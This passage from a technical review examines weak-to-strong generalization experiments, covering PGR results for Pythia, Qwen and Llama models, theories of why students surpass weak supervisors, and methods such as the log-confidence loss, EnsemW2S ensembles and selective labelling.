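| 1.4B → 2.8B | 69.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% | −0.41 | 0.40 |

All six students did worse than their supervisors, the opposite of the usual result. This may come partly from how the researchers made the labels. The supervisor wrote an answer to each question and the researchers chose the closest option as the label, whereas they scored test questions by comparing the likelihoods of the given options. If the undefined column is the accuracy of the weak labels, the 410M supervisor's labels were only about 56% correct, three or four points below its test score in two of its three pairings. Five of the six students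 scored within about a point of their labels' accuracy, so they may have learned all they could from those labels.

In the three pairs with the 410M supervisor, student accuracy stays at about 56% as the student grows from 1B to 2.8B, but PGR climbs from −0.75 to −0.17. PGR climbs because only the ceiling rises. The students' shortfall against the supervisor stays the same but is divided by a wider gap, so PGR moves closer to zero.

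The ARC result is misleading in a different way. The table shows one student, Pythia-2.8B, with each of its five supervisors on the random split. The student's ceiling is 35% to 36% with all five.

| Supervisor of Pythia-2.8B on ARC | Supervisor | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 24.6% | 30.9% | 0.60 |
| 160M | 24.3% | 31.0% | 0.60 |
| 410M | 28.0% | 31.2% | 0.40 |
| 1B | 30.5% | 32.1% | 0.36 |
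| 1.4B | 33.4% | 32.4% | −0.59 |

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is highest when the supervisors perform at chance. The student, Pythia-2.8B, scores about 31% with these supervisors' labels and 32% with the best labels, so its score barely depends on the supervisor. PGR falls with better supervisors because their scores approach the student's. The simplest explanation for the student's steady score is that it could already answer some ARC questions before this training. Its untrained score would test that, but the ladder's tables do not include it.

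When the supervisor performs at chance, PGR on ARC stays between 0.5 and 0.8 for every student from 410M upwards. Student accuracy rises from about 27% to 31%, roughly in step with the ceiling. Taken alone, these PGRs could misleadingly suggest that supervision by a tiny model works well at every size.

The easy-hard split of ARC is even worse. Every supervisor and every student scored below 25%, probably because the researchers kept for the test the questions that a small Pythia model tended to get wrong. In seven of the 15 pairs, the ceiling was below the supervisor. When Pythia-70M supervised Pythia-410M, the supervisor scored 22.5%, the ceiling 19.3% and the student 17.1%. The formula gives this pair a PGR of 1.69, even though the student scored lower than its supervisor.

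QuaRTz's easy-hard split is the most informative part of the ladder. Three pairs have a supervisor clearly above chance and a gap of at least 12 points. The student beat its supervisor in all three.

| QuaRTz, easy-hard split | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B → 1.4B | 54.5% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 1B → 2.8B | 54.1% | 58.1% | 73.1% | 0.21 |
| 1.4B → 2.8B | 59.7% | 62.5% | 73.2% | 0.21 |

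Recovery looks flat, but the standard errors of these PGRs are between 0.09 and 0.15, so a moderate rise or fall could be hidden. For the 2.8B student, PGR climbs from zero with the 70M supervisor to 0.08 with the 160M and 0.18 with the 410M, which resembles the growth with supervisor size that Burns and colleagues reported. However, all three supervisors scored within about 2.5 points of chance on the hard questions, so PGR is rising here because the labels are beginning to contain information, and it stops rising once the supervisor can do the task a little.

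*EnsemW2S* reports standard errors from its three runs, most of them below one point. These measure variation between runs. If every run used the same test questions, they leave out the sampling error of about 1.8 points that comes from having only 784 questions. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the variation between runs, so a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, compared with about two when there are many runs. For the 2.8B student of the 1B supervisor on the random split, the reported standard error is 1.4 points, so the interval extends almost 6 points each way, or about 0.5 in PGR after dividing by the gap of 11.2 points.

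### Other families and larger models

*EnsemW2S* also tests several sizes of GPT-2 plus Qwen-1.8B on SciQ science questions, using the code that Burns and colleagues released. Qwen-1.8B is about as large as GPT-2-XL, the biggest GPT-2, but it had a much higher ceiling and recovered a smaller share of its gap. The researchers conclude that capability is a better basis for comparing models than size. When a series of models mixes families, a bend in the curve may reflect only the switch from one family to another.

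*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* avoids this by testing two families separately, Pythia from 70M to 1B and GPT-2 from its smallest size to XL. The models had to pick the more harmless of two answers. In both families, a given student became more accurate as its supervisor grew. The task is too easy for precise PGRs, though, because the smallest supervisors already score 92.5% (Pythia) and 91.0% (GPT-2). Even if the ceiling were 100%, the smallest Pythia supervisor would be only 7.5 points below it. If the ceiling were 95%, the student's sampling error on the 4,000 test comparisons would alone give PGR a standard error of about 0.15.

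Training time can change a comparison between sizes. In the same experiments, the larger students' accuracy fell towards that of their supervisor, the smallest model, with additional passes through the weak labels. GPT-2-XL eventually dropped below its supervisor, which the paper attributes to the larger model's greater capacity to fit the supervisor's errors. Training every size for the same number of passes may therefore put the largest model at a disadvantage if that number is too high.

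For larger models, the evidence comes from individual supervisor-student pairs and narrow ranges of size. *EnsemW2S* used Qwen2.5 3B to supervise Qwen2.5 7B on the random splits of QuaRTz and ARC. The student beat its supervisor on both, scoring 85.0% against 81.3% on QuaRTz and 56.7% against 54.0% on ARC. PGR was about 0.5 on both, well above most of the Pythia results with competent supervisors, but this comparison alone does not show that PGR rises with model size.

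However, the Qwen student learned from the weak labels and also from the half of the data with true labels, which the Pythia students did not see. According to the paper's description of its baselines, the researchers also trained a 7B model on the truly labelled half alone. That model scored 83.5% on QuaRTz and 56.0% on ARC, so the weak labels added only 1.5 and 0.7 points. Most of the student's lead over its supervisor came from the true labels, so its PGR is not comparable with Pythia's.

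Larger models do not necessarily leave a wider gap between the weak model and the strong ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used Llama 2 7B to supervise Llama 2 13B, and also tested pairs from different families at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The paper treats performance gap recovered (PGR) as invalid when the weak model beats the strong ceiling, and it leaves at least one PGR blank for the commonsense dataset HellaSwag. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* has more pairs, but its students are too similar in size to show a trend.

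*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tests a full grid of teacher and student sizes, but in pretraining, with students of up to 8 billion parameters. The student learns from the teacher's next-token predictions, and both models train on 50 billion tokens. Teachers smaller than their students still improved the students' accuracy on downstream tasks and their predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text. On text like the training data, smaller teachers helped larger students less, and every smaller teacher made the 8B student worse. Whether weak supervision became less useful as the student grew thus depended on the test, which is a reason not to expect one size trend for all measures. The experiment involves no classification labels and no PGR, so it is only indirect evidence about the claim of Burns and colleagues.

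### Which trends survive

The most reliable trend is that a given student becomes more accurate with a better supervisor. With Pythia-2.8B as the student on QuaRTz's random split, accuracy rises from 50% under the smallest supervisor to 68% under the largest, roughly ten times the sampling error of either score. The same trend holds in two model families in the harmlessness experiments. The effect is small where the student's score hardly depends on the labels, as on ARC, and it does not show whether the student beats its supervisor.

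The evidence that larger students do better under the same supervisor is weaker. Larger students do score higher on ARC, but this could happen even if the labels were useless, because larger models know more before training. On QuaRTz's random split, the 410M supervisor's students did not improve with size. The 1B supervisor's students improved by 2.6 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. Gains on the easy-hard split are similarly modest. We would need untrained scores at every size to separate better use of the labels from better prior knowledge.

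PGR shows no trend with model size once the chance-level supervisors and the narrowest gaps are excluded. Burns and colleagues' claim that PGR grows with model size therefore remains unconfirmed in open models, but the Pythia experiments are too weak a test to contradict it. The original claim concerned the median over 22 datasets and a ten-million-fold range of pretraining compute, and recovery was highest with the largest students. The usable Pythia results cover only models from 410M to 2.8B parameters, a sevenfold range, on two datasets considered separately. Even after training on true labels, the 2.8B model answers barely a third of the ARC questions correctly, so these experiments could not detect growth in recovery that begins only in more capable models.

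The dense Qwen3 models would allow a stronger test. Researchers would need tasks on which the smallest model is clearly above chance and the largest has room to improve. With a gap of 20 points between supervisor and ceiling accuracy, about 600 test items per dataset would keep the student's contribution to PGR's standard error near 0.1, and averaging over many datasets would reduce it further. Researchers would also have to report the fixed-supervisor and fixed-student curves separately, along with the accuracies used to compute them, so that readers could distinguish a change in the ceiling from a change in the student.

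## Why can the student surpass its supervisor?

A student can surpass its supervisor when pretraining has made the right answers easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues proposed a version of this idea, and later work has made it precise enough to test. Researchers have compared the two models' internal representations and errors, measured how far the trained student departs from the supervisor's labels, and tracked how the effect changes during pretraining. The evidence from language models is mostly correlational, and the proofs cover simpler kinds of training than most experiments use.

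### Errors that the student's representations cannot express

A language model turns each input into a representation, a long list of numbers, and computes its answer from that list. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) treats fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to fixed representations, so the model learns only how much weight to give each number. The paper divides a representation into a principal part, whose patterns are stable across samples of data, and a remainder. Under the paper's assumptions, only what a model learns through the principal part affects its answers to new items.

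The supervisor's errors then come from what its principal part cannot express, and the student copies only the errors that its own principal part can express.

In their worked example, the true label y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The student's representation contains y itself, along with many faint noise terms. The supervisor's representation contains only a noisy version, √0.6 × y + √0.4 × z, where z is unrelated to y. The supervisor's best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49z, which has a mean squared error of 0.40. The student trains on these predictions, but z has no counterpart in the principal part of its representation. On new items it therefore predicts about 0.6y, which keeps the supervisor's tendency to underestimate but drops the noise, for an error of 0.16.

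The student in this example still fits its training labels almost perfectly. It memorises them using the faint noise terms, which barely affect its predictions on new items. A close fit to the weak labels during training therefore does not prove that the student will repeat the supervisor's errors on new items.

The general result concerns the difference between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling:

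mean squared difference ≈ ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

Here y is the list of true labels for the student's n training items. The matrix P_w keeps the part of any list of labels that the supervisor can express through its principal part, and I − P_w keeps the rest. P_s does the same for the student as P_w does for the supervisor. The whole expression measures how much of the true labelling the student could learn but the supervisor could not. The weak labels get this part wrong, and the student reproduces the error.

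Xue and colleagues make a prediction without true labels by dropping y and calculating the operator norm of P_s(I − P_w), the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch any list of labels. A value near 0 means the student can express almost nothing that the supervisor can't, so training on weak labels should hurt its performance little. If the value is near 1, the student can fully express at least one pattern that is almost absent from the supervisor.

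The researchers tested the measure with Qwen-7B as the student and 28 small language models as supervisors, including Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5 0.5B. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), product reviews (Amazon Polarity) and commonsense reading (Cosmos QA). The theory requires fixed representations, but fine-tuning all of the models' parameters changed them, so the researchers used the pretrained models' activations instead. On all three datasets, student error tended to rise with the norm, and the rank correlation between the two was strong.

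The best correlations somewhat overstate how well the measure predicts, because Xue and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each dataset, over 98 combinations, and reported the best result. With the worst combination the correlation was still about 0.6. For 28 supervisors, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, so the measure has predictive value but its strength is uncertain. It did better than a simple measure of size, since among the supervisors with smaller activation maps, the number of activations hardly predicted the student's error, while the norm still did. The researchers also found strong correlations in two simpler settings where only a final linear layer was trained. In one, 22 text-embedding models supervised a stronger one, and in the other, 150 small transformers supervised a model of molecules.

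All of these correlations are with the student's error, not with its lead over the supervisor. A better supervisor usually produces a better student, so a measure that only detected good supervisors would also correlate with student error, even if no student surpassed its supervisor. Comparing the norm with the supervisor's accuracy as predictors of student error would show how much the norm adds.

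According to the theory, greater size helps a student ignore errors if it concentrates the task into a few strong directions, as in the example, where one number carries the label. Size does not always help, because if a student's principal part could express every possible labelling, P_s would keep everything and the student would copy all of the supervisor's mistakes. The experiments did not test this implication, since each kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor. It would count against the theory if larger students copied fewer errors even though their representations overlapped more with the supervisor's blind spots.

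### Mistakes that the two models do not share

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compares the models' answers instead of their representations. Two models with the same accuracy may fail on different questions, and each can then learn from the other. The paper hypothesizes that a student gains more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. The paper therefore corrects for the agreement expected at the models' levels of accuracy:

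similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose both models give the correct answer an average probability of 0.8 on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. If their observed agreement is 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Unrelated mistakes give a similarity of 0, and complete agreement gives 1.

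Before training each student, the researchers calculated its similarity to its trained supervisor, so this measure could predict how much the student would improve. Across the 12 pairs and 15 datasets, similarity had a correlation of −0.85 with improvement. Students tended to improve more when their mistakes had overlapped less with the supervisor's.

Much of this relationship comes from differences in initial accuracy. A student that doesn't yet know a task has more to gain, and it also tends to disagree with a supervisor that has been trained on it. After controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35. Similarity alone accounts for about 72% of the variance in improvement, but only about 12% of the variance that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained. The remaining relationship is statistically significant, though the 180 runs reuse the same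 seven models and so are not fully independent.

The paper also reports that the trained student answered 71.9% of the questions correctly where the supervisor was wrong and the strong ceiling was right. These successes fit the original idea that weak labels bring out what the student already knows. The student also answered 42.2% of the questions correctly where the supervisor was right and the ceiling was wrong, which the paper attributes to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

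That second figure probably overstates what the supervisor passed on. A strong model trained on true labels will get some borderline questions wrong in one run and right in another. A second ceiling model, trained with a different random seed, would therefore get some of these questions right without learning anything from the supervisor. Subtracting its score on them would give a better estimate.

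There are also few questions that only the supervisor gets right. The paper estimates that a student combining its own abilities with everything the supervisor knows would reach 89.2%, compared with 86.3% for a student trained on true labels. If the higher figure counts every question that either model gets right, only the supervisor is right on about 3% of questions, and only the student trained on true labels is right on about 10%. In that case, bringing out the student's own knowledge is the larger source of improvement in these experiments.

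As models get larger, their mistakes may become more alike. The same paper compared 130 models from a public leaderboard on two difficult benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If supervisors and students improve together, this trend would leave them less to learn from each other. But the paper compared models of similar accuracy, so this result doesn't show what happens when a much larger student learns from the same small supervisor.

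None of this establishes that the student improves because its mistakes differ from its supervisor's. To test that directly, researchers would have to make a student less similar to its supervisor without changing its ability, which the paper describes as an open problem. A more practical test would pair one student with several equally accurate supervisors whose errors overlap with the student's to different degrees. If the student improved equally under all of them, that would be evidence against the explanation.

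### How far the student departs from its labels

The misfit inequality links the student's gain to its disagreement with the weak labels after training. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved it for tasks in which models predict a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Both errors are mean squared distances from the true values. Misfit is the mean squared distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's.

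For example, suppose a student represents four items identically, so it has to give them all the same prediction. The true value of each is 10, and the supervisor labels them 8, 10, 12 and 14. The supervisor's squared errors are 4, 0, 4 and 16, an average of 6. The student fits the labels best by predicting their mean, 11, so its squared error is 1. Its squared distances from the labels are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average to a misfit of 5. The student's error of 1 equals the supervisor's 6 minus the misfit of 5. Predicting the mean cancels the scatter in the labels, but the student still predicts one unit too high because the supervisor's labels are one unit too high on average.

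The proof relies on three assumptions, none of them about the supervisor. The student must find the closest fit to the weak labels among the functions it can learn. Those functions must form a convex set, which means a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. The set must also contain the true function.

If the student's predictions move a small step towards the truth, the result is, by convexity, still something the student could have learned. It cannot be closer to the weak labels, because the student already has the closest fit. The student's predictions, the truth and the weak labels therefore form a triangle whose angle at the student's predictions is at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, and rearranging gives the inequality.

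When the student cannot represent the true function, a large misfit may simply mean that the student is bad. If the true values in the example were 8, 10, 12 and 14, the supervisor would be perfect, but the student would still predict 11, with an error and a misfit of 5 each. The inequality would require an error of −5 or less, which is impossible. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the inequality for students that come close to the true function and see a limited number of labels. This version adds error terms, and halving those that depend on the number of labels takes 16 times as many labels.

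The earlier example with the blurred label follows the same rule. The supervisor's error is 0.40, and the misfit on new items is the 0.24 contributed by the noise z, leaving a student error of 0.16. In this case, misfit and representations describe the same mechanism, because the student departs from the labels exactly where its representation cannot represent the supervisor's errors.

In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. These results carry over only partly to language-model experiments. Convexity holds when researchers train only a final linear layer, but in general it fails when they also train the rest of the network. The tasks are also usually classification, where the standard training objective is cross-entropy, which penalizes assigning low probability to the label.

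Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to classification, but they changed the usual training procedure in two ways. Their objective uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and changes when the two are swapped. Standard training averages the log-ratio using the supervisor's probabilities, whereas theirs uses the student's. They also replace the student's single final layer with a weighted average of several. The remaining error term shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows, and in their experiments the gain tracked the misfit well with about 100 layers. Neither proof covers ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

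*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It considers a supervisor whose systematic error is a simple function that the student can learn. If nothing keeps the student near its pretrained state, it learns the error along with the task. The misfit is then zero apart from noise, so Charikar and colleagues' inequality does not guarantee a gain either. The two analyses differ mainly in what they assume about the supervisor's mistakes.

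Keeping the student close to its pretrained state helps only up to a point. If η is the strength of that pull, Somerstep and colleagues show that

student's error ≥ (1/(1 + η))² × supervisor's error + (η/(1 + η))² × pretrained student's error

With η = 1, the student's error is at least a quarter of each of the other two errors. It may be lower than either, but it can reach zero only if both do. In the illustration, GPT-3.5 learned to talk like a pirate from answers written by Falcon 7B, an open model. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it replied in pirate style but gave no rhymes, although it had answered correctly before the training.

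Under its assumptions, the misfit inequality rules out students that do worse than their supervisors. Yet all six Pythia students with competent supervisors did worse than those supervisors on QuaRTz's random split. These experiments measured accuracy and trained models to generate text, so they do not contradict the theorem, but they show that its assumptions can fail badly with small models. The assumption that most likely failed is that the student can express the true function, since these students were far from perfect even when trained on true labels.

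Larger models should come closer to meeting that assumption, because their better representations let them approximate the true function more closely. They also have more capacity to fit the supervisor's mistakes, which reduces the misfit and therefore the guaranteed gain. The inequality does not determine which effect is stronger. If accurate, well-pretrained students often departed far from their supervisors' labels without improving on their supervisors, that would be evidence against misfit as an explanation for language models.

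### What pretraining contributes

The first three explanations take the student's existing knowledge as given. Yao and colleagues ask how much pretraining a student needs before it can surpass its supervisor.

In their theory, each input is a list of d numbers, and the right answer depends only on how far the input extends in one direction, which the model has to find. A model that starts from a random direction has a correlation of about 1/√d with the right one, or 0.01 if d is 10,000. An earlier result shows that when the task has no linear or quadratic trend and the number of training items is proportional to d, such a model makes essentially no progress, even with true labels. It therefore stays worse than any supervisor that has learned part of the task.

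Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If this direction is close enough to the correct one, the student starts in a region where training moves it towards the truth despite errors in the weak labels. Its distance from the truth then falls to a limit set by the learning rate and the supervisor's bias. This result also requires a reasonably informative supervisor and small training steps.

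The guarantee is narrow. In the three worked examples, the proven region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the right direction, although in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees. The proof places the student inside this region, so it guarantees an advantage only over supervisors outside it. In the simulations, only students with a good starting direction surpassed the supervisor. They did so quickly, then slowly drifted back towards its level as training continued.

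The students in the language model experiments were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One-billion-parameter models supervised them in judging which of two answers was more helpful or more harmless. The researchers froze each student and trained only a linear layer on top of it, for one pass through the data. They averaged the helpfulness results over five random seeds. In both families, the students improved with pretraining and then levelled off, with some fluctuation.

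Most of Pythia's early failures occurred in roughly the first 15 checkpoints, which cover only about 3% of its pretraining because Biderman and colleagues saved checkpoints much more densely at the start. The threshold is therefore low for these tasks, and every experiment on the finished Pythia-6.9B is far beyond it. Pretraining may be necessary for the effect, but this result does little to explain why one finished model gains more than another.

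A student's performance may depend on how easily a linear classifier can read the task from the model's activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the accuracy of such a classifier, called a linear probe, accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance across checkpoints and was a better predictor than pretraining loss. But the students were also linear classifiers on frozen activations, so part of this correlation comes from the experimental setup. The result would be more informative if the students' internal layers had also changed during training.

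The paper's claim that pretraining is essential applies to language models. It acknowledges that in other theoretical models, students can surpass their supervisors without pretraining, through strong regularisation or differences in architecture. It would count against the claim if students trained from random parameters reliably surpassed their supervisors on ordinary language tasks.

The theory predicts that larger models will improve once pretraining makes a task accessible, then plateau at a level that depends on the supervisor. A larger student could then surpass its supervisor on harder tasks without continuing to gain on easy ones. Repeating the checkpoint experiment with students of several sizes would test this. If pretraining matters mainly because it makes the task easy to read, students of different sizes should perform about equally well under the same supervisor whenever their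 probes are equally accurate. If larger students consistently performed better, that would show that size contributes something else.

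## Do methods that improve weak supervision on small models work on larger ones?

Researchers have tried few of these methods at more than one scale, and the evidence so far does not show that gains on small models reliably carry over to larger ones. The log-confidence loss does little for small students but helped the largest GPT-4 models most. In 2026, AI agents at Anthropic searched for better methods using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Their best method closed nearly the whole gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling. A different method, which had closed about three-quarters of the gap, made no measurable difference when applied to the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.

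### The log-confidence loss

The log-confidence loss adds to plain training on weak labels a pull towards the student's own current answer:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's rounded prediction)

CE is cross-entropy and α is the weight of the added term. The rounded prediction is 1 if the student's probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Adding the two terms has the same effect as training on one blended label:

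blended label = (1 − α) × weak label + α × rounded prediction

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. The student's prediction rounds to 1, so the blended label is 0.65 with α = 0.5 and 0.825 with α = 0.75. Plain training would pull the student down to 0.3 and reverse its answer, whereas either blended label would make it less sure but keep its answer at "yes".

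If the student had assigned "yes" a probability of only 0.6, the blended label would still be 0.65, because rounding discards the student's confidence. So despite its name, the loss protects the student's predictions even when they are uncertain or wrong. It should help only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor.

A student could also satisfy the added term by answering "yes" to everything. Burns and colleagues prevent this by setting the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits their balanced datasets but would be hard to do for free-form answers. They raise α gradually over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels dominate at the start.

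In experiments by Burns and colleagues, the loss slightly hurt smaller students and helped most when a very large student had a very weak supervisor. It also reduced how much students copied the supervisor's errors. When the gap in strength was wide, choosing the stopping point by true labels instead of weak ones added 15 percentage points to PGR under plain training but only about 5 with the loss, so the students had copied fewer errors that stopping early could avoid. However, the largest students were trained with α = 0.75 and all the others with 0.5, so some of the apparent effect of size may be due to the weight.

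EleutherAI tested the loss on the model pair from its replication, with Llama 3 8B as the student. The team expected little effect because Burns and colleagues saw only small effects when the student had around 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute. Llama 3 8B falls in that range if GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and training compute grows with the square of a model's size.

The loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 informative datasets. If the two methods were equally good, it would win on 16 or more only about once in 75 attempts. Tests that account for the size of the differences gave weaker results. A one-sided paired t-test of whether the average difference is above zero gave p = .135. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences and so is less affected by extreme ones, gave p = .079. Neither meets the usual standard of .05. For the Wilcoxon result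 to be this much weaker than the count, the five datasets where the loss did worse must have had some of the larger differences. This suggests that at 8B the loss usually helps a little but occasionally hurts by more than it typically helps.

### EleutherAI's null results

EleutherAI tried several other changes to the training, and none gave a consistent improvement.

One method was repeated relabelling. A student that has surpassed its supervisor can supply better labels than the supervisor did, so the team relabelled the training set with the student's predictions, trained a fresh copy of Llama on them, and then repeated the process once. The new copies did not consistently outperform the first student, though the procedure had looked safe because a perfect imitation would at least match that student. Burns and colleagues had more success with a related method, bootstrapping, in which each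 model labels data for a slightly larger one. It raised PGR in chess, especially for the larger students, but brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

The team also tested two alternative losses. The entropy loss blends the weak label with the student's unrounded prediction, so the label in the example above would be 0.6 instead of 0.65. The confidence-window loss trains only on items the student is still unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy.

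The remaining experiments used probes, simple classifiers fitted to predict the weak labels from activations in Llama's middle layer. A nearest-neighbour probe labels each item according to the 50 items with the most similar activations, while a logistic-regression probe uses a weighted sum of the activations. The team hoped these simple classifiers would pick up the patterns most prominent in Llama's representation and miss the supervisor's quirks. They used the probes' predictions directly, trained Llama on those predictions, and used the probes to discard the 10% of items where probe and weak label disagreed most. All three uses did worse than plain training on many datasets, though the probes occasionally beat the student.

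EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything Llama knows about these tasks, and warns that the null results may not hold for larger models. But small size can't be the whole explanation, because Burns and colleagues also saw no benefit from LoRA, stronger weight decay, dropout or added label noise in preliminary experiments on the GPT-4 family. They found that keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but no longer helped at 70% to 80%.

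### Combining several weak supervisors

*EnsemW2S* leaves the student's training alone and tries to improve the labels. It adapts AdaBoost, a classic method that trains a series of weak classifiers, each concentrating on the errors of those before it, and lets them vote. The adaptation treats each token of an answer as a separate item:

1. Give every token in the correct answers the same weight.
2. Draw a sample of tokens according to their weights, and train a copy of the small model on those tokens only.
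3. Measure the copy's error, counting each token by its weight. Stop if the error is no lower than that of the small model before any training.
4. Give the copy a vote, as defined below, and raise the weights of the tokens it got wrong.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for up to five copies in all.
6. To label a new question, multiply each copy's probabilities for the next token by its vote, add them up, draw a token and continue to the end of the answer. For multiple-choice questions, use the option closest to the generated answer.

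If ε is the copy's weighted error and ε₀ the error of the untrained model, then

vote = log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(ε₀/(1 − ε₀))

The vote is zero when the copy is no better than the untrained model and grows as the copy's error falls. With ε₀ = 0.6, an error of 0.5 gives a vote of 0.41, and an error of 0.4 gives 0.81.

The main experiments used copies of Qwen2.5 3B to supervise Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Math-MC is a multiple-choice mathematics dataset. The scores for the easy-hard split are for hard questions.

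| Dataset and split | Single supervisor | Ensemble | Student of single supervisor | Student of ensemble | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| QuaRTz, random | 81.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Math-MC, random | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| ARC, easy-hard | 43.0 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 51.2 |
| QuaRTz, easy-hard | 81.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
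| Math-MC, easy-hard | 33.0 | 37.0 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 60.9 |

The student gained between 1.3 and 3.9 points. The paper's text gives the gain for the last row as 1.17 points, but that figure is the student's remaining distance from the ceiling. The student's lead over its supervisor shrank on all three random splits when the ensemble replaced the single model, from 2.7 points to 1.7 on ARC. The ensemble was a better supervisor, and part of that improvement carried over to the student. Whether such a method helps larger students therefore depends mostly on how much the supervisors can be improved.

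The results on smaller models are harder to explain. Across the 15 Pythia pairs, the ensemble's students always did better on QuaRTz's random split, by 1.4 points on average and with no clear trend in student size. On the easy-hard split they did better in 13 pairs, although in 14 pairs the ensemble was less accurate on hard questions than the single model it replaced. Supervisor accuracy therefore can't explain those gains. The ensemble's mistakes may be less systematic and so easier for a student to ignore. Uneven tuning may also explain the gains. The number of copies in the ensemble varies from two to five between pairs that share a supervisor, which suggests that the researchers chose it separately for each student. This would have given the ensemble several chances to do well, compared with one for the baseline.

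On SciQ, with supervisors and students from GPT-2 and Qwen, the ensemble again made the supervisors more accurate. But in the easy-hard version, the students did not benefit when the models were very small or were GPT-2-XL or larger. This is the only part of the study in which the gain disappears for the largest models, and even those have fewer than 2 billion parameters.

### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

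*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces some weak labels with the student's own answers. Like the log-confidence loss, it favors the student's answers over the supervisor's labels, but it does so item by item, based on an estimate of whether the student can answer correctly.

To get that estimate, the researchers have the student answer questions from a different dataset, usually ARC, and mark each answer right or wrong against the true labels. They then train the student to predict those marks. For a new question, the resulting classifier gives the probability that the student's answer is right. If the probability is above 0.8, that answer becomes the training label. Otherwise, the weak label is kept but moved slightly towards the labels of similar questions in the same batch. For example, if a weak label is 0.4 and the labels of similar questions average 0.9, the new label is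 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45.

The student was Qwen 14B, and the datasets were SciQ, CosmosQA and BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The figures are again accuracy percentages.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor's score | Plain training | Log-confidence loss | Selective labels | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
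| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 1.8B | SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen 1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen 1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

Selective labels beat plain training in all six comparisons, by 2.5 to 5.4 points, but their margin over the best competing method was sometimes negligible. On BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor, for example, another modified loss reached 83.3%.

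In the table, the log-confidence loss helped a 14B student in four of the six comparisons, made no difference in one, and lowered the student's performance below its supervisor's on BoolQ when GPT-2 was the supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that the loss helped most with the weakest supervisors, but here both the largest gain and the only clear drop came with the weaker supervisor.

Some of the benefit of selective labels has little to do with selection. In one control, with Qwen 1.8B as the supervisor, the researchers trained the same classifier but kept all the weak labels. This control produced 75% of the full method's gain over plain training on SciQ, 67% on BoolQ and 36% on CosmosQA. Training on ARC's true labels, even indirectly, evidently made the student better at these tasks. People supervising a superhuman system could supply such labels only for questions they can answer themselves.

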